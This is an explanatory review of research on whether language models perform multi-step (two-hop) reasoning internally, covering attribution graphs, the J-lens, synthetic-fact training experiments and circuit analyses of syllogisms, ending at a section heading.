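Lindsey and colleagues built a substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku that imitates its MLP layers with 30 million features, which are easier to interpret than neurons. They ran the sentence through the substitute, traced which features activated which others, and grouped features with similar meanings by hand. The resulting diagram, an attribution graph, has four main connections:

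- The Dallas features activate features related to Texas.
- The features for the word "capital" activate features that push the model to name a capital city.
- The Texas features and the name-a-capital features together make "Austin" more likely.
- The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly, without going through Texas.

The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers tested the graph by changing the same features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the most likely answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), which are state capitals but of the wrong states. When they suppressed the name-a-capital features, the model produced words that were not capitals.

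They then replaced Texas. To find features for California, they ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. They went back to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues did the same with four other places:

| Replacement for Texas | City used to find its features | New answer | Probability | Strength of the new features |
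|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | Sacramento | 97% | 2× |
| Georgia | Savannah | Atlanta | 78% | 2× |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | Victoria | 92% | 8× |
| China | Shanghai | Beijing | 66% | 8× |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | Constantinople | 93% | 8× |

A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would still have produced Austin, because the sentence still mentioned Dallas. The training text is also unlikely to have contained many sentences linking Dallas to Constantinople. The model must therefore have a step that takes a place and produces its capital, and that step accepts several kinds of place. However, places that are not US states needed features four times as strong, perhaps because the step had adapted to US states in this sentence.

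The experiment has two other limitations. The researchers pushed features well beyond their normal levels, so the swaps don't show how much the shortcut contributes without intervention. They also chose to publish successes, and their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas result therefore shows that two-step recall happens, but not how common it is.

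*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compared circuits for the Dallas and Oakland sentences. About 64% of the early-layer features carried over when the city changed, while later features specialised in promoting a particular answer. This is consistent with the model using the same procedure for both cities until the final steps, which produce different answers. However, both sentences contain the words "capital" and "state", so many early features would probably carry over regardless of how the model then reached its answer.

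### The J-lens

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimated that interpreting the attribution graph for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a quicker method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. For each token in the model's vocabulary, it finds a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say that token, immediately or later in the text.

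The method starts by measuring how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the last layer:

J<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂**h**<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂**h**<sub>ℓ,t</sub>

Here **h**<sub>ℓ,t</sub> is the residual stream after layer ℓ at word position t, and **h**<sub>final,t′</sub> is the residual stream after the last layer at position t′, which is the same as t or later. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how much a slight change in each number in the earlier activation changes each number in the final one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text.

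On a single prompt, the Jacobian would mix up what an activation generally disposes the model to say with how that prompt happens to use it. Averaging over many prompts isolates the general tendency. To read an activation **h**, the researchers apply this average and then the model's own final step, which turns an activation into a score for every token:

lens(**h**) = softmax(W<sub>U</sub> norm(J<sub>ℓ</sub>**h**))

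The norm function rescales the activation, W<sub>U</sub> is the table of numbers that produces the scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens at the top of the list are the words that the activation makes the model more likely to output. Each row of W<sub>U</sub>J<sub>ℓ</sub> is the J-lens direction for one token.

The J-space is the set of activations that can be made by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations at any layer. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens produces mostly noise in the first third of the layers and shows little except the next word in the last few. In the layers between, it often shows words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

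For example, the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" never names the animal. In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider". To test whether the model uses this step, Gurnee and colleagues swapped spider for ant:

**h**<sub>new</sub> = **h** + (c<sub>ant</sub> − c<sub>spider</sub>)**v**<sub>spider</sub> + (c<sub>spider</sub> − c<sub>ant</sub>)**v**<sub>ant</sub>

The vectors **v** are the J-lens directions for the two words, and each c is the amount of that direction in the original activation. If the activation contains 5 units of spider and 1 unit of ant, the swap subtracts 4 units of spider and adds 4 units of ant, leaving 1 unit of spider and 5 of ant. Everything outside these two directions stays the same. When the researchers made this swap at every word position, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

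### How often the swap changes the answer

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 two-hop prompts, each time replacing the bridge entity with a random item from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the model's top answer became the one that matched the new item. Swaps succeeded on 54% of the prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates would be very hard to explain if the models had only memorised each question with its answer. The failures are less informative, since the swap may have missed much of the model's representation of the bridge entity.

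The successful swaps might have changed the answer directly. Spiders and the number 8 often go together, so the spider direction might contain a little of 8, and the ant direction a little of 6. Swapping them could then produce 6 without the model looking up how many legs an ant has. To test this, the researchers also swapped the directions for the two answers and compared the layers at which each swap worked. If the spider swap worked only because its directions contained the answers, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the bridge entity took effect a median of about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, so the model apparently uses the bridge entity before it has computed the answer.

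Another experiment tested which part of the representation the model uses. For each bridge entity in 90 two-hop prompts, Gurnee and colleagues collected other prompts that implied the same entity through different clues and asked different questions about it. They averaged the activations from these prompts and subtracted the average for all the bridge entities, which gave them a representation of China, for instance, that did not come from the J-lens. They split each representation into a part made of 25 J-lens directions, which typically held 10–15% of its variation, and a remainder, then swapped each part separately.

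| What the researchers swapped | Prompts where the answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The J-space part of the averaged representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space contents for the original concept held fixed | 6% |

The remainder held most of the information but had much less effect on the answer. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers stopped it from changing the J-space, so later layers were probably using the remainder to rebuild the concept there. A probe trained on the full activation could therefore identify China largely from numbers that contribute little to the answer.

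### One concept, many questions

If the model stores facts once and combines them as needed, the same representation of a country should work in many questions. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". They replaced France with China in the same way each time, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent.

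The full test had four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four items and four kinds of question in each. Swapping every ordered pair of items within a category gave 12 swaps for each kind of question, or 192 in total. The matching answer came first in 76 swaps (40%). When the researchers doubled the amount they subtracted and added, it came first in 101 (53%).

Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space to begin with. The researchers measured this by how closely the activations pointed in the concept's J-lens direction. Countries scored highest and were the easiest to swap, while number words scored lowest and swapping them worked poorly. The model may do arithmetic with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the tokens for number words. The experiment can't distinguish between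 these explanations.

The lens did reveal intermediate numbers in a calculation. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answered 49. In the later layers, 21 topped the lens's list first, then 42, and finally 49 near the end. Activation patching showed that the same depths mattered for the answer. This example is harder to attribute to memory than a question about France, because the training text could contain only a small share of the possible combinations of four numbers.

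The swap from France to China shows that several later steps can use the same representation, but not that those steps are general in Shea's sense. The model still has to have memorised that Beijing is China's capital, and the step that retrieves this fact may work differently from the one that retrieves the language. The prompts also named France outright, so the test covers only the second step of a two-hop question, from the bridge entity to the answer.

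### Nanda's replication

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, to review the paper. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda was persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, and found the swaps in multi-step questions especially convincing. He regards the J-lens as a useful but noisy approximation of this memory. It shows which intermediate results the model stores, but little about how the model computes them.

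Nanda considered an alternative explanation for two-hop recall. In "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the activation for "Paris" might be roughly the activation for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. The model could then work out in parallel that the topic is French and that the answer is a capital city, and add the two together. It would not need to identify France before looking up its capital. Replacing the activation for "France" would still change the answer, because it is one of the two parts of the sum.

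This would be more general than a lookup table, since the same addition would work for many countries. But it would only work if training had put each capital in the right position relative to its country, which can't have happened for an invented country whose capital appears only in the prompt. Nanda thinks the explanation is unlikely for Anthropic's models, because swapping the country in the middle layers worked much better than swapping the answer. If both words shared a general French direction, the two swaps should have worked about equally well.

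Nanda and colleagues Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia also repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swaps between languages worked again, and swapping English words in the middle layers could change an answer in another language. On two-hop questions, replacing the bridge entity had a weak effect, and replacing the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris, for which the addition account may be correct.

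The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed to replicate. Nanda says this could be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model. Both explanations are plausible, but the best evidence about timing still comes from Anthropic's own models. The replication is therefore stronger evidence for a shared working memory than for a strict order of steps in two-hop recall.

### Does the intermediate step come first?

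If a model combines facts one at a time, each bridge entity should appear in its activations before the facts that depend on it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two small models, GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B, with questions that require two to four facts. The analysis covered questions that a model answered correctly and for which it knew every fact involved.

The researchers used a method called Patchscopes, which copies an activation into a different prompt and has the model generate a description of it. The second prompt lists names with descriptions, such as "Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation", and ends with a placeholder. They replaced the placeholder's activation with the one they wanted to read, then checked whether the description included the bridge entity or the answer.

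For Llama 3 8B, the table compares the average earliest layer at which the first bridge entity could be read at the question's subject with the earliest layer at which the answer could be read at the question's last word.

| Facts to combine | First bridge entity, at the subject | Answer, at the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Layer 4.6 | Layer 10.1 |
| Three | Layer 4.1 | Layer 4.6 |
| Four | Layer 5.6 | Layer 4.2 |

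The two-fact questions showed the expected order, consistent with the results for Dallas and the spider. In the four-fact questions, the answer appeared first, before the model could have worked through the chain. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They propose that early layers recall many facts that fit the question as a whole, sometimes including the answer, and that attention heads in later layers pick out the relevant one.

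An early answer might be only a guess that later layers either reinforce or do not use. The last few words of a question often narrow down the possible answers, especially when the answer must be a country or a language. Patchscopes also produces noisy descriptions from early layers, although the four-fact result for Llama 3 held up when the researchers filtered out doubtful ones.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the early recall affects the answer by disturbing activations at different words and measuring how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, disturbing early layers at the last words did more damage than disturbing them at the subject, and the damage grew with the number of facts. In Llama 3, the stronger model, disturbing the last words did much less damage than disturbing the subject. Liu and colleagues compare the early recall to intuition, which can influence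 a judgement without being part of the reasoning. Weaker models seem to depend more on this recall. It could also explain why models sometimes answer a multi-fact question correctly while getting one of the single facts wrong.

A model that recalls a fact for a simple question evidently doesn't always recall it when the fact is part of a longer one. When Llama 3 could recall every fact involved, it answered 59% of the two-fact questions correctly, but only 41% of those with three or four facts. GPT-J answered 44% correctly with two facts, 27% with three and 19% with four. When the models failed, the later facts were harder to find in the early layers, and the answer often didn't stand out from the bridge entities in the later layers.

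### How examples strengthen the step

In the experiments described so far, the question specifies which facts to combine. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) made the task harder by omitting that information. One prompt was "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa,". The correct continuation is "Ottawa", because Oshawa is in Canada and Ottawa is Canada's capital. The prompt doesn't name the countries or state the rule, so the model has to infer from the examples that each city is followed by its country's capital.

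The researchers studied Gemma 2 27B and tested whether it represents the country separately from what the question asks for. They used two prompts with different kinds of answer:

1. "Shenzhen, 86. Nantes, 33. Oshawa," asks for a telephone code, and Oshawa's country is Canada.
2. "Lausanne, Bern. Okinawa, Tokyo. Florence," asks for a capital, and Florence's country is Italy.

Researchers copied the output of a few attention heads from a prompt whose answer was Canada's telephone code into a prompt asking for another country's capital. The model moved towards "Ottawa", which is not the right answer to either prompt. The heads carried the country, and the model then found its capital. If the heads had carried the finished answer, the model should have moved towards Canada's telephone code.

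Two heads in layer 24 had the strongest effect. The researchers copied their output from prompts about universities and telephone codes into prompts about cities and capitals. The expected capital, which had usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands, became the model's top prediction more than 40% of the time and was among its top ten at least 73% of the time. Other heads, mostly in later layers, represented the kind of answer the prompt called for. The result also held for puzzles that linked products, founders and headquarters through an unnamed company, although the model was less accurate on these.

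This is strong evidence that Gemma handles the country and the type of answer separately. It doesn't rule out Nanda's alternative, because a general Canadian direction could combine with a general capital-city direction in the same way.

The number of examples in the prompt strongly affected how the model used the country. The figures above come from prompts with 20 examples. With two examples, copying the heads' output still left the expected capital ranked around 1,000th or lower in about 30% of cases. The heads already distinguished countries to some extent, but the rest of the model made little use of this. Similarly, in the experiments on ABA patterns, more examples mostly strengthened a signal that Gemma 2 2B already had. On the city puzzles, that smaller model had only a weak and noisy version of the mechanism and was much less accurate than the larger one. A researcher who tested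 only the small model, or the large one with two examples, could easily have concluded that the model didn't use the country at all.

### Why familiar concepts leave the question open

In all the factual questions above, the last step retrieves something the model learned in training. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced spider with ant, the model had already learned that ants have six legs. A general procedure for combining facts would give this result, but so would a set of narrower links, such as one from spiders and legs to 8 and another from ants and legs to 6, as long as they took their input from an earlier step. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers need to ask about an animal whose number of legs the model has never learned and state that number in the prompt.

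The J-lens is poorly suited to this test because it has directions only for single tokens. A made-up name such as "blicket" would probably split into several tokens, whose directions would reflect all the ordinary words that contain them. Familiar concepts can cause the same problem, as with "prompt injection", which appears in the lens as two separate words. Gurnee and colleagues describe ways to build directions for longer words and phrases, though they think these methods could be improved.

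The averaging method from the 90-prompt experiment could get around this. A researcher could write many prompts that introduce blickets with 14 legs and feps with 10, average the activations for each animal, and replace the blicket average with the fep average in a question that identifies the blicket only by a clue. If the model uses a general procedure, its answer should then change from 14 to 10. The researcher would have to vary the numbers between prompts, because otherwise the averages might contain the answers themselves.

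Even then, the J-lens would show only part of what the model needs, because it lists active words without showing how they are connected. If the list contained "spider", "legs" and "eight", the model could connect them from memory. If it contained two invented animals and two numbers, the model would also need to track which number belonged to which animal, perhaps with something like the binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt found. Those IDs would not appear in the list, because they don't correspond to any word.

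## Can models reason with newly learned facts about invented entities?

Researchers can test whether a model can reason with newly learned facts by training made-up facts into its parameters. The model then has to recall the facts, because the prompt doesn't state them, and it can't have learned the answer beforehand, as it might have for a question about a real subject such as spiders or Texas. In one experiment, models learned that Russ is married to Hay and, from separate texts, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers then asked where Russ's spouse was born. Nothing in the training data linked Russ to Showing, so the models had to recall both facts and combine them.

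A wrong answer can have three causes. Training may have failed to store one of the facts, or it may have stored the fact where the later step can't access it. The model may also lack a general step that uses the answer to one lookup in another. Only this last cause is evidence against a general procedure.

### Long training and the missing second copy

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 2,000 invented entities with 20 facts each. The model saw 5% of these facts only on their own (isolated facts). The other 95% also appeared in two-hop examples (practised facts), with about seven examples for each fact.

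After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned its training data almost perfectly but correctly answered at most 9% of new two-hop questions about practised facts. With roughly 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of them correctly. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. After two million steps, the model still scored zero on questions that combined isolated facts.

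The length of the delay depended on the ratio of two-hop examples to single facts, while the total amount of data made little difference. With 18 examples per fact, the model reached 97% on new questions before it had finished learning the training data. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that combining facts takes less space than memorising answers, and the saving grows with the number of two-hop examples per fact.

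They also traced how the model combined facts after grokking. The layers up to layer 5 retrieve the bridge entity, and higher layers look up the second fact. The higher layers therefore need their own copy of that fact. Training stores a copy there only if the fact served as the second step in some example, and the isolated facts never did.

The same kind of transformer did much better at comparison. Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 entities values for attributes such as age and trained a model to say which of two entities was older. It learned to compare even entities whose values had never appeared in a training comparison. The model can look up both ages at once in the lower layers, so one copy of each fact is enough. It may still have memorised the comparisons, since each attribute had only 20 possible values and therefore 400 ordered pairs. But it could look up facts it had seen only in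 isolation, so the failure at composition was not due to a general inability to use such facts.

### One made-up fact or two

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ran the Russ and Hay experiment on four pretrained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. They made up 693 chains, each linking a person, a spouse and a city. For 450 of the chains, training included both single facts and the two-hop question with its answer. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, each in 30 wordings.

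The models recalled the facts, and they did well on the new two-hop questions when they first wrote down the spouse's name. When they had to answer immediately, all four scored at chance. The researchers could measure the probability of the right city in two of the models, and it was no higher than that of a randomly chosen city.

The order of the layers can't be the whole explanation. If training scattered facts evenly through the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck. Balesni and colleagues also forced the order in Llama by training the first facts into layers 0–12 and the second into layers 12–24, but accuracy stayed near chance. They then rewarded the model for representing the spouse in a middle layer, which it learned to do for the training questions but not for new ones.

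The result changed when only one of the facts was made up. In 17 small datasets, Llama learned facts about fictional people, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. It already knew some facts about Scala. After training, it recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. Without writing any steps, it correctly answered about 20% of the two-hop questions, which required combining a new fact with an old one. It would have scored about 64% if it had combined the facts whenever it knew both, so it did this roughly a third of the time.

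Balesni and colleagues call this definitive evidence of latent reasoning. The result does rule out a stored answer, because no text linked Nadia to the year of Scala's release. However, learning the new fact might have made the activations for Nadia resemble those for Scala, so that the model became more likely to output anything associated with Scala. That would be closer to association than to two consecutive lookups.

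Llama also answered some questions correctly when two made-up facts appeared in the same training document. This is weaker evidence of reasoning, because the model can link Russ and Showing directly when one document mentions both.

### Did the model store the facts?

A model that can recite a sentence may still be unable to use the fact in it. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes a model trained on biographies of invented people. It could predict the first word of each fact from the preceding biography text with over 99% accuracy. After further training on questions about half of the people, it could answer almost no questions about the other half. Training on varied versions of the biographies helped. Tests for stored facts should therefore use questions worded differently from the training text.

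In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) wrote five versions of each biography for 100,000 invented people and trained small GPT-2 models on them. For people who never appeared in two-hop text, the models correctly answered up to 97% of single-fact questions but only about 1% of two-hop questions, a gap too large for missing facts to explain.

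The researchers then added two-hop sentences about some of the people to the training text, in nine combinations of formats. In the best case, accuracy on new two-hop questions about those people reached 76%. For everyone else it stayed at 1–2% in every format, even though the best-case model answered 82% of single-fact questions about them. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the extra text taught links specific to those people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

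### Facts stored in the wrong place

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt provide the clearest evidence that location matters in *How do language models generalize to implications of facts*. They taught OLMo 7B, an open model, to associate 20 invented people with 20 real cities. In one version, the new fact came first in a two-step chain, so the model had to go from a person to their city and then to the city's language. In the other, it came second, so the model had to go from a landmark to its city and then to the person.

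The researchers repeated the training with some layers frozen, so only the remaining layers could store the new facts. The table shows the average rank of the right answer among 20 options, where 0 is perfect and guessing gives about 9.5.

| Frozen layers | New fact first: the fact itself | New fact first: two-hop question | New fact second: the fact itself | New fact second: two-hop question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
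| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First two-thirds | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Last third | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

The model learned the facts perfectly every time, but it could use them well only if those needed for the first step were in early layers and those needed for the second step were in late layers.

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, studied a similar problem with real but obscure facts from biomedical and academic databases. Before training, the models could recall at most about 6% of them. One chain goes from embryos to a gene expressed in them, IGFBP3, and on to a drug that targets this gene. After training, Qwen 2.5 7B recalled 99.6% of the biomedical facts but answered only 12.4% of the questions that chained two of them. Dai and colleagues call this difference the knowing–using gap:

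Gap = accuracy on single facts − accuracy on questions that use them

For Qwen, the gap is 87.2 percentage points (99.6 − 12.4). When models do learn to chain a fact with others, they usually do so long after memorising it.

The researchers used self-patching to find out whether the missing information was somewhere in the model. This method copies the activation at the entity's name from one layer to another within a single question, unlike ordinary activation patching. If the answer becomes correct, the information was already in the model, but in a layer where it had no effect.

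Dai and colleagues tried every pair of layers throughout training and followed two facts in detail. No move helped until the model had memorised the fact, after which some moves produced the right answer. For one fact, the range of helpful moves kept growing until the model no longer needed any. For the other, the range stopped growing before the model reached that point, probably because a model that already recalls a fact correctly gets almost no further training signal from it.

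Self-patching raised Qwen's accuracy on chained questions from 12.4% to 50.4%, though this is a best case because the researchers chose the layers by seeing which worked best. Copying an activation from an unrelated fact raised accuracy to only 19.4%, and asking the model to write out its reasoning raised it to 39.0%.

Copying an activation from a late layer to a middle one also sends it through some layers twice, so part of the gain may come from extra computation. But copying from early layers to middle ones, which skips layers, also helped. That favours the explanation that the information was in the wrong layer.

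The researchers then built this into training by penalising differences between the entity's activation halfway through the layers and three-quarters of the way through. This nearly doubled accuracy on chained questions in two Qwen models and raised it by about a fifth in two Llama models, without reducing recall. The models still answered most chained questions incorrectly, so misplaced facts are at most part of the problem.

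Recall may be a poor guide to which facts a model can use. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which support further conclusions, from inert facts, which a model can only recall. Facts generalised better after fine-tuning if a linear method could easily read them from the activations beforehand, and this measure predicted generalisation better than recall did.

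### Is the bridge entity the same in every context?

Even if a fact is stored in the right layer, the model can't use it when the second step of reasoning can't process the first step's output. When a model retrieves Hay as the answer to a question about Russ, the resulting activation may differ from the one it computes when it reads the name "Hay". Balesni and colleagues suggested this mismatch as a possible reason for their negative result.

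In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer trained on nearly the same data as Wang and colleagues' model represents an entity the same way in different contexts. They took a two-hop question with a known answer and replaced the bridge entity's activation at layer 5 with its activation from a different, single-fact question. For example, they might replace Hay as Russ's spouse with Hay as somebody else's boss. If the model represents Hay the same way in both contexts, it should still answer "Showing".

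Early in training, the replacement usually made the model's answer wrong. It began to work at about the time the model started to solve new two-hop questions about practised facts. Replacements taken from isolated facts began to work later, as the model got better at questions with an isolated fact in the first step. This timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that a consistent representation lets the model reuse its second step.

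A consistent representation was not enough for the model to answer two-hop questions whose second fact was isolated. On single-fact questions, the model finds the answer by layer 5, so the upper layers only pass it to the output and never have to look up a fact. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers to look up isolated facts from activations, without any new two-hop examples, accuracy on these two-hop questions rose substantially.

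They also built a looped version, which runs the same four layers twice, so both steps use the same stored facts.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Partial success, late in training | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | Near chance | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% |

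On facts from Wikidata written in ordinary language, the looped model scored 79% when only the second fact was isolated and 66% when both were.

An ordinary looped transformer almost never succeeded in Zhang and Chen's experiment with two separate worlds, perhaps because they used only two examples of two-hop reasoning per practised fact, compared with about seven here. Their own designs worked when they scored only the final answers. When they scored every word, as developers do with real language models, the best design reached an average peak of 78% on the second world and then got worse, with final accuracy ranging from 14% to 86% across runs. The models could still recall both facts but failed at the second step, so training can apparently produce a second step that generalises and later damage it.

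### The identity bridge

In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) remedied the mismatch by adding training examples in which the input and correct output are the same bridge entity, so that "Hay" leads to "Hay". With these examples, which they call the identity bridge, small transformers answered two-hop questions without any two-hop examples in training.

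However, the remedy also worked in a one-layer model that can't take two steps. In this model, each word in the question adds a fixed score to every possible answer, and the model picks the answer with the highest total. The made-up numbers below illustrate how such a model can get the question about Russ right.

| Word in the question | Hay | Another person | Showing | Another city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
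| Russ | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Spouse | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Birthplace | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 7 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

"Birthplace" raises the scores of all cities equally, so the 2 points that "Russ" adds to "Showing" determine the answer. No training example linked Russ to Showing. Lin and colleagues proved that this link arises in the one-layer model because training favours solutions that share structure between tasks. The identity examples connect Hay as an answer to Hay as a subject, so Russ gains some of Hay's link to Showing. Without those examples, the two cities have equal scores.

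A standard GPT-2 model had a similar pattern of scores. Accuracy also fell in both kinds of model as the researchers increased the number of possible answers per subject from one to nine, which one would expect if the models relied on direct links. When the researchers kept correct identity examples for only some of the bridge entities, accuracy roughly matched the share of entities with correct examples, so the models had evidently not learned a procedure that extended to the rest.

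Lin and colleagues looked for direct links in real models by fine-tuning them on single facts and then leaving the first relation out of the question. They used a prompt saying that a novel "was born in the city of", rather than asking where its author was born. The author's birthplace became much more probable on this prompt for questions that fine-tuning had turned from wrong to right, but only slightly more probable for those the models still got wrong.

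This suggests that the models answer at least partly through a direct link from the novel to the city. But a model might process the prompt as if it were about the author, since novels don't have birthplaces, and then go from the novel to the author and from the author to the city. Replacing the author's activation while the model reads the shortened prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

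Stronger regularisation, which pushes training towards simpler solutions, made small transformers more accurate when each subject had several possible answers. It also made the activations for "Russ's spouse" more similar to those for "Hay", which brought them closer to what a real two-step procedure requires.

### The order of training

If a model learns a general step from facts to their consequences, Feng and colleagues propose that it does so when it is trained on a consequence of a fact it already knows. Training can then strengthen a route from the stored fact to the consequence. If the model is trained on the consequence before the fact, it can only memorise the consequence.

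To test this, the researchers invented two relations. A person can "dax" a city and "wug" an animal, and each city has its own animal. If Tokyo's animal is the tiger and John daxes Tokyo, then John wugs the tiger. OLMo learned facts of both kinds about 80 people, in different orders. It then learned only which cities 20 new people dax, and the researchers tested whether it could work out which animals those people wug.

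The model could do this if the dax facts had come before the wug facts or been mixed in with them, but not if they had all come afterwards. It had learned the facts about the original 80 people equally well in each case, so an ordinary recall test would have shown no difference.

Feng and colleagues then tried to move the step from one model to another. They took the change in parameters from learning the wug facts after the dax facts and added it to a model that knew different dax facts about the same people. The average rank of the right animal improved from 9.1 to 1.1. Adding the change from learning the wug facts alone improved it only to 8.4. The first change had therefore carried over a way of using stored facts, along with some memorised answers. The step works for new people, but the experiment is no evidence that it would work for new relations.

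### Longer chains

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how much training data small GPT-2 models need to combine more than two facts. Their larger dataset had 500 invented people and 20 relations. The table shows the smallest training set they tried that produced at least 80% accuracy on new questions.

| Facts to combine | Possible questions | Questions needed in training | Share of possible questions |
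|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| Three | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| Four | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

The models didn't memorise every question, since the share of questions they needed to see fell as the chains got longer. Probes also found each successive intermediate person in a deeper layer. But the models needed a hundred times as many examples when a chain had two more facts, which shouldn't happen if they could simply repeat one general step.

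Models seem to need more examples for longer chains because there are more possible combinations of relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two steps, 20,000 examples were enough for four-fact chains. Teaching the models shorter chains first also reduced the number of examples they needed, but longer chains still required more. These tests are easier than those with isolated facts because the researchers drew the training and test questions at random from the same pool.

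### When the facts are in the prompt

Researchers can rule out storage problems by putting the facts in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025) did this with a very simple question in *Physics of Language Models*, a later part of the series with the invented biographies. The prompt gives three people's birth years and says that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of them. The model then has to complete a sentence with the birth year of someone in the second group.

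Guessing among the three years would be right 33% of the time. Of 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters, only the largest transformers did noticeably better, at about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. All 64 models were trained only to predict text.

After further training, Llama 3 8B answered some of Balesni and colleagues' two-hop questions about made-up people when the prompt contained the relevant facts mixed with facts from ten unrelated chains. In *Composition Collapse* (2026), a Qwen model of similar size often failed to combine facts about fictional entities from the prompt, even when it had answered every sub-question correctly. The most likely explanation for such failures in models of this size is that the general reasoning step is missing or unreliable. Larger models may well do better, and none of these experiments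 tested the strongest current ones.

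## Are memory and general procedures separate inside a model?

Models trained on made-up facts often recalled every fact but failed to combine two of them. This could mean that a model keeps its facts in one place and its reasoning mechanism in another. If so, the mechanism should work the same way on every subject, and researchers should be able to damage either part without harming the other.

Neuropsychologists apply a similar test to patients with brain injuries. If an injury impairs memory but not reasoning, the reason may be that the memory tasks were harder. A second injury with the opposite effect rules out that explanation. Neuropsychologists call the combined pattern a double dissociation and treat it as good evidence that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

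### A circuit for syllogisms

Syllogisms are a natural place to look for a procedure that ignores subject matter, because their validity depends only on their form. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) studied how GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They picked the letters at random and counted the model as correct if it scored C higher than B, which it did 67% of the time.

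To find the components responsible, they replaced the second B with a new letter, which breaks the link between the premises. They then used activation patching to see which activations from the intact prompt restored the preference for C. The model seems to reach C by correcting an initial mistake:

1. Some heads find the earlier phrase "A are" and promote the letter that followed it. This favours B, the wrong answer.
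2. When the model reads the second B, other heads detect that B has already appeared.
3. A head in layer 11 uses this information to lower the score of B.
4. Heads in later layers carry C to the final position, and the model's preference shifts from B to C.

Kim and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the outputs of attention heads with average values. Performance fell when they did this to the circuit's own heads, but not when they did it to all the other heads. They did not replace the outputs of the MLPs, so the MLPs may also contribute. The circuit passed the same tests with numbers instead of letters, and with "each" instead of "all".

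A mechanism that handles any letter is non-content-specific in Shea's sense, but it may not be a rule of logic. Lowering the score of whichever term appears twice gives the right answer here. It would probably also produce C after "All B are A. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", where C doesn't follow. For example, all dogs are mammals and all dogs bark, but not all mammals bark. Kim and colleagues tested 15 forms of syllogism, all of them valid, so their results can't show whether the mechanism is a rule of logic. GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on these forms ranged from 4% to 84%, and the circuit was necessary and sufficient in the four forms where accuracy was above 60%.

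### What happens when the letters become words

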